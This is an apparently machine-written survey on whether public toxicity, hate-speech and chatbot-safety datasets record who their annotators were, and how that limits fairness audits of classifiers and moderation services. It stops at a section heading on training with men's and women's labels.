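# Annotator demographics in public toxicity, hate-speech and chatbot-safety datasets, and what their absence means for fairness research

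## How safety labels are made, merged and released

Online platforms and chatbot developers use automatic classifiers to find toxic, hateful or unsafe text. Some classifiers score comments on forums or social networks. Others, called guard models, label chatbot prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Developers train and test these classifiers largely on datasets of texts that people, called annotators, have read and labelled. Annotator attributes are the facts that a dataset's makers record about each annotator, such as age, gender, race, education, politics or country.

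People disagree about which texts are hateful, and some of this disagreement is between demographic groups. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. A classifier trained on such labels reproduces the annotators' judgements. Researchers need information about the annotators to find out whether those judgements fit some groups better than others, but most public datasets do not include it.

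### How a text gets its label

*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) documents each step of a fairly typical project. The team collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. Abusive tweets are rare, between 0.1% and 3% of the total depending on the label, so the team added tweets with strongly negative wording and at least one offensive term to a random sample. They recruited annotators through CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, at a starting rate of five cents for ten tweets.

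Before starting, annotators had to confirm that they had read a definition of each label. The first version offered seven labels, but annotators confused several of them in trial rounds on 300 tweets. The team dropped "cyberbullying" and merged "offensive" and "aggressive" into "abusive", leaving four labels: abusive, hateful, normal and spam. Five annotators then judged each of 80,000 tweets. At least four agreed on about 56% of the tweets, and three agreed on another 37%. For the rest, two votes were enough to decide the label.

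Many projects are much smaller. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) examined 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. Only 29 used crowdsourcing. In 47, every annotator judged every text, which is practical only with a small team, and none of these teams had more than seven members. Thirteen relied on a single annotator per text at some stage. Where researchers divided the texts among a pool of annotators, most sent each text to two people and some to as many as five. With only two judgements on a text, researchers studying how men and women read it can at best compare one man with one woman.

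Some researchers also shape the pool before labelling begins by screening annotators on their approval rate in earlier tasks or giving them a test. About half of the papers in the survey by Wang and colleagues do not make clear what quality checks they used, if any. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, reports that requesters judge annotators partly by how little they disagree with their peers, and that annotators who fear losing their pay try to guess what the requester wants. Both habits make labels look more uniform than opinions are, and no later release of data can undo that. The review also describes a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels that a model proposed. Checkers tend to accept plausible suggestions, so in these datasets a checker's age or race probably reveals less about where the label came from.

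### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

The meaning of a disagreement between annotators depends on their instructions. Researchers ask annotators for their own views in descriptive annotation, and to apply a fixed policy regardless of those views in prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues, who proposed the two terms, argue that dataset makers should explicitly choose one. Researchers studying how opinions on hate speech differ need descriptive annotation, while a platform that wants a model to enforce its content rules needs prescriptive annotation.

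They ran an experiment to show how much the choice matters. Sixty annotators in the UK, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the criteria question with only a one-sentence definition.

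Agreement averaged 74% in the opinion group, 94% in the guideline group and 72.5% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa corrects such figures for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three groups scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15. The opinion group's 74% agreement gives a low kappa because people assigning the two labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree about 67% of the time.

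The experimenters had picked tweets on which the original annotators split two to one, so the low scores overstate how much people disagree about ordinary posts. The gap between the groups is still very large. The short definition given to the control group produced no more agreement than a request for personal opinion, which is a problem for existing datasets because many give annotators little more than a short definition. Röttger and colleagues placed 11 English abuse datasets on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive. They rated three as very descriptive and two as very prescriptive. The other six fell in between, and two of these, including a widely used Twitter dataset by Davidson and colleagues (2017), followed neither approach clearly.

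Annotator attributes matter most obviously under descriptive annotation, where a label is an opinion and data users need to know whose it is. Under prescriptive annotation, a difference between groups suggests that annotators misread the guidelines or that the guidelines are incomplete. Röttger and colleagues still recommend diverse annotators in this case, because no guideline covers every case and annotators use their own judgement where it doesn't. Someone who thinks policy alone should determine the label, however, may see little use in recording attributes beyond detecting these problems.

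### Merging the judgements

Standard training methods are designed for one correct answer per text, so most dataset makers merge the annotators' judgements into an aggregated label. A majority vote keeps the label that most annotators chose. Averaging turns the votes into a score, such as 0.6 when three of five annotators call a text toxic. In adjudication, an expert (often one of the researchers) decides the cases on which annotators differ. Wang and colleagues found a simple majority rule in 48 of the 135 datasets. For 27 datasets the researchers brought in annotators from outside the original pool, and for eight they settled disagreements in meetings. For nine datasets they deleted the texts on which annotators disagreed, which removes the hard cases from training and testing.

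The argument for merging labels is that individual annotators make mistakes. Suppose each annotator answers a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in five, independently of the others. The chance that three or more out of five are wrong about the same text is about 6%, so a majority vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. But a majority vote suppresses sincere disagreement in the same way. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but a fifth of the pool reads a text differently from everyone else. With five annotators drawn at random, the minority reading wins about 6% of the time, and about a third of draws include nobody who holds it.

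More complex statistical methods do not solve this problem. Dawid and Skene's classic model (1979) estimates a true label for each text and an error rate for each annotator. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, explains that models of this kind treat disagreement as a sign of unreliability. An annotator who consistently disagrees with the others is therefore hard to distinguish from one who consistently makes mistakes.

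In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators. In a dataset of emotion labels, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of 1,481 annotators agreed very weakly with the majority label, and Black annotators agreed with it less on average than white annotators did. The researchers acknowledge that some of these annotators may have done poor work, which is one reason to publish each annotator's labels so that others can check.

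### Four levels of release

Prabhakaran and colleagues sort public datasets into four release levels, according to how much of the original record their makers publish.

At level 1, the public file contains only the aggregated label. The Twitter data of Founta and colleagues are the standard example. The 2019 repository record describes about 100,000 rows, each with a tweet's identifier and its majority label. The later record *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* describes a restricted file that adds the text of the tweets and the number of votes for the winning label. With this file, a user can see that "abusive" won with three votes, but not whether the other two annotators chose "hateful" or "normal".

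Level 2 is the label distribution. For each tweet in their dataset, Davidson and colleagues give the number of annotators who chose hate speech, offensive language or neither. A researcher can use these counts to identify the tweets annotators disagreed on, but not to tell whether the same annotators were repeatedly in the minority.

Level 3 consists of annotator-level labels, with each judgement listed separately under an anonymous identifier. In the Gab Hate Corpus, for example, 18 annotators made 86,529 judgements on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, or about three per post. Level 4 adds annotator attributes. Prabhakaran and colleagues' example is the sentiment dataset by Díaz and colleagues (2018), which is not a safety dataset. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) present a hate-speech dataset at the same level in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*. Xu and Jurgens list race,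 gender, sexuality, age, education, income and political ideology among its annotator attributes.

| Release level | What a user sees for a text that three of five annotators called toxic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aggregated label | "Toxic" | Twitter abuse data of Founta and colleagues |
| 2. Label distribution | 3 toxic, 2 not toxic | Twitter data of Davidson and colleagues |
| 3. Annotator-level labels | Annotators 4, 9 and 17: toxic; annotators 2 and 11: not toxic | Gab Hate Corpus |
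| 4. Annotator-level labels with attributes | The same, plus the age, gender, race and so on of annotators 2, 4, 9, 11 and 17 | Sentiment data of Díaz and colleagues |

Researchers can find groups of like-minded annotators from annotator-level labels alone, but they need annotators' attributes to learn who is in each group. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, trained models that build a numerical profile of each annotator from that person's labels. In one dataset, the profiles of 819 people who had labelled tweets about Black Lives Matter, elections and Covid-19 spread out along a spectrum. Deng and colleagues suggest that the spectrum may reflect political belief, but the dataset has no public attributes to check this against. They also sorted the profiles from the sentiment dataset of Díaz and colleagues, where attributes were available, into five clusters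 and found that the typical demographic features differed between clusters.

Researchers use the citation "Kennedy et al. 2020" for two different datasets. Prabhakaran and colleagues mean the Gab Hate Corpus, which was published in a journal as Brendan Kennedy and colleagues (2022), *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*. Elsewhere the citation refers to a paper by Chris Kennedy and three co-authors, and through it to Measuring Hate Speech. That paper is now titled *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), but *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) lists it under its old title, which begins "Constructing interval variables". Both *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) and *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) use "Kennedy et al., 2020" in this second sense. Confusing the two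 datasets can lead a reader to the wrong release level, because the Gab Hate Corpus has 18 annotators and no annotator attributes, while Measuring Hate Speech has a detailed profile of each annotator.

### Three groups that a system can treat unfairly

A moderation system can be unfair to the people a text is about (the target group), the people who wrote it (the speaker group) or people who judge texts the way some annotators do (the annotator group). Detecting each kind of unfairness requires different data.

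With aggregated labels, researchers can test whether a classifier misses hate against Muslims more often than hate against women by comparing the share of hateful texts it misses for each target. Someone must have recorded whom each text is about, but a reader can usually tell this from the text itself. The more common obstacle is that datasets leave out some targets. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) found that few datasets include hate aimed at people for their age or body image. In a sample of 15 heavily used datasets, up to 16% of the texts with a detectable target fell into a category that the datasets' creators had left out of their definition or their procedure.

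For speakers, the usual worry is that a classifier flags harmless posts by Black users more often than harmless posts by white users. Aggregated labels are again enough for the comparison, but the researcher also has to know who wrote each text, or at least in what dialect. That information is scarce. Röttger and colleagues point out that Davidson and colleagues share nothing about the demographics of the Twitter users whose posts they collected.

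An annotator-group audit tests whether a system's outputs agree equally well with the judgements of different groups of annotators, such as older and younger ones. The researcher scores the system against each group's own labels and compares the scores. This requires level 4 data. Level 3 data can show that a system agrees badly with certain individuals, but not what those individuals have in common. Even at level 4, the number of annotators per text limits what an audit can establish. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single text requires dozens of annotators, if not hundreds.

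The annotators' judgements also affect the tests for targets and speakers, because those tests use the aggregated label as ground truth. Yu and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues (2022) in which more conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If annotators like these decided most votes in a dataset, a classifier that reproduced the resulting labels perfectly would pass a speaker audit with no false positives, because every harmless post in African American English that it flagged would already be labelled "toxic".

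### How much the makers of datasets disclose

Of the 135 datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues, 78 have no report of annotator demographics. Age and gender are the most common items, at 33 datasets each, followed by language at 32. Education appears for 18, as does nationality or other location information. Ten include a proxy for socio-economic status, such as income or profession, and seven include annotators' earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. Sexual orientation appears for six and political leaning for three.

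These are counts of what researchers report about their pools of annotators. Researchers less often release attributes linked to each label. Founta and colleagues asked every annotator of their English-language tweets for gender, age, income, education and nationality. Their paper reports that 66.6% were men, and that 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. The public files contain none of the annotators' answers, so readers can't work out whether Venezuelans called more tweets hateful than Americans did.

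Recent papers vary just as much. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a summary table of its 16 annotators, who were all men from the same country and mostly non-native speakers of English. Its labels could not be used to compare men and women, however they were released. An appendix to *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset in six languages, lists each of its 17 annotators by identifier, with their age band, gender, country, politics, religion and sexual orientation. This table is level 4 data if the label file uses the same identifiers. But each language had only three annotators, so any difference between groups would be hard to separate from a difference between individuals.

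Two inventories indicate roughly how many datasets reach level 4. Deng and colleagues built a benchmark called TID-8 from eight public datasets in which annotators disagree and every label can be traced to an anonymous annotator. Only two of the eight include annotator demographics. One is the sentiment dataset of Díaz and colleagues. The other is HS-Brexit, an abusive-language dataset with six annotators, which records only whether each annotator is a Muslim immigrant.

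Xu and Jurgens searched for datasets with annotator attributes and list 24. Roughly 13 concern toxicity, hate, offence or chatbot safety, and the others cover subjects such as irony, sarcasm, emotion, paraphrase and people's preferences between chatbot replies. The attributes differ widely between datasets. A dataset on misogyny in Arabic includes annotators' gender and religious beliefs, while one on Indonesian hate speech includes their disability, ethnicity, religion, education and presidential vote, among others.

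Researchers who study annotator groups rely on even fewer datasets. *Who and What?* (2026) uses four that combine separate judgements, annotator characteristics and graded scales. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also uses four, two of which are versions of the same chatbot-safety dataset, and *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* uses two. All three studies use a toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues (2021), so a peculiarity of its annotators could show up as a finding in each.

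## Hate-speech datasets that release one label per text

Three Twitter datasets published between 2016 and 2018 became standard for training and testing hate-speech classifiers. Each provides one label per tweet. Their creators used very different labelling methods and disclosed different amounts about the annotators, but users of the public files cannot trace a judgement to a person or a group.

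### Who labelled the tweets

Waseem and Hovy did most of the labelling for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016) themselves. For two months they searched Twitter for slurs and for terms that attract abuse, such as the hashtag of the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules, whose female contestants drew many sexist tweets. They retrieved 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither, using eleven criteria partly derived from critical race theory. A tweet meets the criteria if, for example, it contains a racial slur, negatively stereotypes a minority or defends xenophobia. This is close to prescriptive annotation, with the people who wrote the policy also applying it.

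Waseem and Hovy then had an outside annotator review their labels. They describe her as a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies and a "non-activist feminist", which is more than most dataset makers disclose about their annotators. Her agreement with them was high (kappa = 0.84), but this probably overstates how often two people reading the tweets independently would agree, because she was checking existing labels. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements, and in 98% of her changes she replaced the label with "neither". For example, they had labelled a complaint about a contestant's lemon tarts as sexist, and she disagreed. The public file lists tweet identifiers and labels, so users can't tell which labels she disputed.

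Waseem and Hovy looked for demographic information about the people who wrote the tweets rather than the annotators. They guessed gender from names and profiles, succeeded for about half of the users, and tested whether it helped a classifier. The classifier's F1 score rose only from 73.89 to 73.93. Just nine users had written all 1,972 racist tweets.

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues set out to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They started with terms that internet users had identified as hate speech on Hatebase.org. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used them, collected 85.4 million of those users' tweets and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained one of the terms. CrowdFlower workers, given a definition and a paragraph of explanation, labelled each tweet as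 hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the majority's choice became its label. The team dropped tweets without a majority, which left 24,802. Davidson and colleagues disclose nothing about who the workers were.

The vote counts that Davidson and colleagues publish show more disagreement over the hate-speech label than over "offensive". A majority called about 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the vote was unanimous for only 1.3%. Roughly three in four hate-speech labels therefore had a dissenter, compared with about three in ten "offensive" labels. CrowdFlower's own agreement score of 92% suggests much less disagreement, but Davidson and colleagues do not explain how CrowdFlower calculated it. If every tweet had three annotators, the published shares imply that two annotators of the same tweet agreed about 77% of the time.

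They also noticed that annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, and they warned that social biases enter classifiers this way. We cannot tell from the vote counts whether the women among the annotators made the same distinction as the men.

Founta and colleagues published a summary of their annotators' answers. Besides the large share of men and of Venezuelans, it shows that about 62% of the annotators were between 18 and 31 and that 58% reported an income of less than €10,000 a year. The annotators came from 114 countries, but people from ten of these produced 81% of the judgements.

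This summary allows a rough estimate of who judged a typical tweet. If annotators received tweets at random, and the national shares (48% Venezuelan and 9.8% American) hold for judgements as well as for people, then about 60% of these English-language tweets had no American among their five annotators, and about 46% had a Venezuelan majority.

| Dataset | Tweets | Who labelled them | What the makers disclose about annotators | Public labels |
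|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 | The authors, with one outside reviewer | The reviewer's age, gender, field of study and feminism | One label |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 | Three or more CrowdFlower workers per tweet | Nothing | Majority label and vote counts |
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 in the paper, about 100,000 in the public file | Five CrowdFlower workers per tweet | Summary of gender, age, income, education and nationality | Majority label; number of winning votes in a later restricted file |

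### What vote counts reveal about a group

Vote counts do put limits on what a group can have thought, and simple arithmetic shows how wide those limits are. Suppose n annotators judge a text, n_A of them from group A and n_B from group B, and a share s of all of them call it toxic. That makes ns toxic votes. Group A can have cast at most n_A of these, so group B must have cast at least ns − n_A. Group B also cannot have cast more than ns votes, or more votes than it has members. Dividing by n_B gives the range for the share of group B that called the text toxic:

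max(0, (ns − n_A) / n_B) ≤ group B's share ≤ min(1, ns / n_B)

If a panel has four annotators from group A and one from group B, and s is 0.2 (one toxic vote), the lower limit is max(0, (1 − 4)/1) = 0 and the upper limit is min(1, 1/1) = 1. The toxic vote could have come from any of the five annotators, so the count doesn't show how the member of group B voted. The same is true of two, three or four toxic votes, so that member's vote is known only when the panel is unanimous.

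Vote counts are slightly more informative when the panel is more evenly split. With three annotators from group A and two from group B, one toxic vote means that between 0 and 0.5 of group B voted toxic, and four toxic votes mean that between 0.5 and 1 did. Two or three toxic votes still leave the full range from 0 to 1. The counts are therefore least informative on the most divided texts, where a difference between groups is most likely to matter.

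Collecting more texts does not narrow the range. If the limits for group B are 0 and 1 on each of 10,000 tweets, they are also 0 and 1 for its average over all of them. Dataset makers could narrow the range without releasing individual votes by publishing each panel's make-up next to its vote count. If annotators received texts at random, panels with two women and panels with none would have judged similar texts, so a difference in their average share of toxic votes would reflect an average difference between women and men. None of the three datasets includes panel make-up.

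When a dataset releases only the majority label, users can infer even less about how each group voted. If a panel of five labels a text "toxic", three, four or five annotators voted that way, and users can no longer tell which texts were unanimous. Any group that makes up less than half of the panel could have voted entirely for the label or entirely against it. The label limits the possibilities only when a group makes up more than half of the panel. If three of the five annotators belong to group B, for example, at least one of them must have voted with the majority.

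All of this assumes that the user knows how many members of each group were on the panel. Nobody outside the original teams knows this for these three datasets, so even unanimity is of little use. Annotators were unanimous on about two thirds of the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' data, but a user can't tell whether any of those annotators were Black.

### Whether majority labels fit some groups better

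Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether majority labels match the judgements of some demographic groups better than others. They could not run this test on hate speech because only one of their three datasets, the sentiment data of Díaz and colleagues, includes annotator attributes. That dataset contains 59,240 judgements by 1,481 annotators on 14,071 texts.

They simplified the five-point sentiment ratings to positive or negative and defined each text's majority label as the one that at least half of its annotators had chosen. They then calculated each annotator's kappa with the majority labels on the texts that annotator had judged, and averaged the kappas by group. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The differences among political moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) were not significant,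 nor was the difference between men and women.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation 0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators). The reported test statistic implies that race accounts for about 0.3% of the variation between annotators. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, because each annotator judged only 40 texts on average. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out every group with fewer than 50 members, which excluded two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators and one non-binary annotator. The cutoff is statistically sensible, but groups this small are the ones a majority vote is most likely to override.

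The reported statistics also contain a discrepancy. The overall test for race, a one-way analysis of variance, gives F(2, 2387) = 3.77, p = 0.02. The second number in the brackets equals the number of observations minus the number of groups, so three racial groups imply 2,390 observations. The dataset has only 1,481 annotators, and each should count once. The paper does not explain the difference. Some annotators may have entered the analysis more than once, in which case the observations were not independent and the p-value is too low. With the same averages, spreads and group proportions but only 1,481 observations, F would be about 2.3 and p about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result suggests but does not establish that majority labels fit White annotators slightly better, on a task that is not hate speech.

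Balayn's (2018) master's thesis, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models*, examines majority voting on toxicity labels and argues that it biases a dataset, and the models trained on it, towards the majority opinion. In the experiments, models became fairer to minority opinions when they were trained on individual judgements and information about each annotator. Here "minority" means people who disagree with most other annotators, whatever their demographic group.

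### Auditing by the writer's dialect

Researchers can still check aggregated labels for bias against groups of writers. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by using an existing language model to estimate the probability that a tweet is in African American English. The model was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data. Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race, since many Black Americans do not use African American English in every context, or at all.

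In the data of Davidson and colleagues, the estimated probability that a text was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the data of Founta and colleagues, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. The correlations with the hate-speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14 respectively.

Next they trained a classifier on each dataset and counted its errors on tweets not used in training. For each label, the table shows the share of tweets to which the classifier wrongly gave that label, out of those that annotators had labeled differently.

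| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta and colleagues | Normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers erred toward flagging tweets in African American English and clearing tweets in White-aligned English. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this. The classifier trained on the data of Davidson and colleagues correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in White-aligned English, so the auditor would have concluded that it worked better for Black writers.

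This test used the majority vote of the CrowdFlower annotators as the correct label. The 46.3% therefore leaves out any harmless tweets that most of those annotators had labelled offensive, so the real rate of unjustified flags could be higher.

Part of the correlation between dialect and offensiveness in the Davidson data may come from how the tweets were selected, before any annotator was involved. Each tweet was included because it contains a term from the Hatebase list. In some tweets the term is a slur that Black speakers commonly use among themselves without hostility, and in others it is a word like "bird" or "charlie". Results for Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, are consistent with this. When Sap and colleagues tested it in December 2018, its scores had a correlation with African American English of 0.31 in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta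 data, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets from a general collection.

The last part of Sap and colleagues' audit avoids both problems by using no toxicity labels and no keyword selection. They ran the two classifiers on 56 million tweets and found that tweets in African American English were about twice as likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". They then used tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their own race, including 374 African Americans. The classifier trained on the Davidson data was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American participants offensive as those by White participants. Instead of annotators' judgement, this comparison relies on the assumption, which Sap and colleagues state openly, that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another.

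It is harder to establish why annotators flagged so much African American English. An obvious possible explanation for the Founta data is that fewer than one in ten annotators were American, and the others may not have known which expressions are harmless among Black Americans. Nobody outside the team can check this, and the annotator profile published in 2018 may not fit the public data. In the original 80,000 tweets, 11% of judgements were "abusive", while in the version of 99,996 tweets that Sap and colleagues used, 27% of tweets carry that label. Founta and colleagues had announced that they would add more tweets likely to be abusive, and if new annotators labelled these, the 2018 profile does not cover them.

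Sap and colleagues ran an experiment to look for a cause. They showed 1,351 tweets from the two datasets to three sets of new annotators, with five from each set judging each tweet. One set saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet and the writer's likely race. Annotators who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could be offensive to anyone. The share was 33.1% with dialect shown and 30.1% with race shown. Only information about race significantly lowered the share of tweets that annotators said offended them personally, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

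Context changes the labels, but the instructions in both conditions also told annotators that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some annotators may have just applied that rule. Sap and colleagues add that people may adjust their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about 75% of their annotators were White. They asked for race, age, gender and political leaning but report results only for the whole pool, so we cannot tell whether Black annotators needed the hint.

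They repeated the dialect analysis on Waseem and Hovy's data but advise caution about the results, citing earlier research that found a single user wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones. With so few writers, a correlation between dialect and label can reflect one person's way of writing.

### Auditing by the group a text is about

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services that websites can use to score comments for hate or toxicity, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Between March and August 2024, the team sent them about five million queries drawn from four public datasets and covering eight target groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+ and Muslim people.

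The services' errors varied widely with the kind of text. The next table compares two of the datasets. Civil Comments contains real people's comments, which tend to be long and explicit. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-generated statements that express prejudice without slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
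|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a mistake. Hartmann and colleagues report that its service classified 70.3% of the ToxiGen texts correctly. Half of those texts were hateful, and the service flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. These figures imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

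Across services, the team found that harmless content about Black, LGBTQ+, Jewish and Muslim people was especially likely to be flagged, while hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people more often went unflagged. For example, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless texts. Some of the group figures rest on little data. Perspective's best result on Civil Comments, for texts about Latino people, comes from a sample of 130.

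These comparisons again used each dataset's labels as the truth, so they relied on the judgement of four different pools of annotators. To make the labels more dependable, Hartmann and colleagues used only texts on which at least three annotators had agreed. For the overall results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, they required all annotators to agree. This filtering removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes the texts on which annotators from different groups are most likely to have disagreed, so the error rates describe the less controversial part of each dataset.

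Even the remaining labels were open to dispute. Two members of the team reread 928 texts that a service had apparently flagged wrongly (false positives) and 1,086 that it had apparently missed (false negatives), all from ToxiGen and HateXplain, another of the datasets. They judged 13% of Perspective's apparent false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 11%. They judged 12% of the apparent false negatives from OpenAI's service not to be hateful and were unsure about another 18%. So for roughly a quarter of Perspective's apparent false positives and 30% of OpenAI's apparent false negatives, the verdict depends on whether one trusts the original annotators or the two researchers, who did not always agree with each other (their kappa was about 0.6).

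The choice of annotators can also favour a particular service. The AUC, a common measure, is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective reached 97% on Civil Comments, which its developer, Jigsaw, also published, but only 70% to 83% on the other three datasets. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective may have been trained on some of the test data. It may also have learned the habits of annotators similar to those who labelled Civil Comments, in which case its score there partly measures how well it imitates them.

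One of the team's tests compares the scores of sentences that differ only in the identity term, such as "Being Christian is fun" and "Being Muslim is fun", so it doesn't rely on annotators' judgements. Averaged over the five services, the Christian version scored 0.36 and the Muslim version 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing "straight" with "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average across the test sentences. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered the scores compared with terms for White people.

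No annotator pool can bias this result, because the auditor needs to assume only that the two sentences deserve the same score. However, the method measures only reactions to identity terms, so it cannot show how often a service misses hateful text without those terms. To measure that, auditors still need people to decide which texts are hateful.

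## Wikipedia and Civil Comments: annotator data released, dropped and partly restored

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed Perspective, has released toxicity data at several levels of detail. In 2017, Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, published each annotator's labels along with annotator attributes (level 4). A version for a machine-learning competition that opened at the end of that year had only majority labels (level 1). For the much larger Civil Comments dataset of 2019, Jigsaw again published individual judgements but left out the annotator attributes (level 3). In 2022, researchers at Jigsaw and Google published new labels for a small part of Civil Comments. The only information they included about each annotator was which of three demographic pools the person belonged to.

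### Ten annotators per comment

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) studies how common personal attacks are on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's work. The researchers collected 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015 and had CrowdFlower annotators label 115,737 of them. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, so the researchers added 78,126 comments by users blocked for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% were attacks.

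At least ten annotators judged each comment, twice as many as in the Twitter data of Founta and colleagues. Annotators had to pass a ten-question test before starting, and about a tenth of their later questions were also tests. The team removed the roughly 2% of annotators whose accuracy fell below 70%. Agreement among the rest, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works when the number of judgements varies between texts.

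Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on these judgements using either the majority label or the share of annotators who saw an attack, which was 0.7 for a comment with seven votes out of ten. In their best model, training on shares raised the correlation between the model's ranking of comments and the annotators' ranking from 0.59 to 0.68. It also raised the AUC for predicting the majority label from 95.9% to 96.6%, so the minority votes helped even with predicting the majority.

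A classifier trained on the share of annotators who called each comment an attack estimates what that share would be for a new comment. The estimate applies to people like those who supplied the labels, so it matters who they were.

The team published the toxicity and personal-attack labels on the data repository figshare, in two records titled *Wikipedia Talk Labels*. Both descriptions say the data includes "some demographic data for each crowd-worker". The fields are gender, age group, education and whether English is the annotator's first language. Annotators could decline to answer, and many did. In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) found demographics for only 2,190 of the 4,053 annotators in the personal-attack data, or 54%.

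Coverage seems better for the toxicity labels. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) gives the gender split there as 55.6% men, 28.6% women and 15.8% other or unreported. Among those who identified as a man or a woman, about two thirds were men. Robert Munro (2017), who worked at CrowdFlower, discussed a similar figure of 65% and noted that the pool was also skewed towards people whose first language isn't English.

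The file has no field for race, sexual orientation or politics, so Sap and colleagues could not have used it to find out whether Black annotators judge African American English differently. But it links thousands of annotators' demographic answers to their individual labels, which none of the three Twitter datasets does.

The wording of the toxicity question makes these attributes more useful. Annotators chose one of five answers, from "very toxic" to "very healthy", and the definitions referred to whether a comment would make "you" leave the discussion or want to continue it. This is close to descriptive annotation, where a difference between groups is not necessarily an error.

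### Training on men's and women's labels separately

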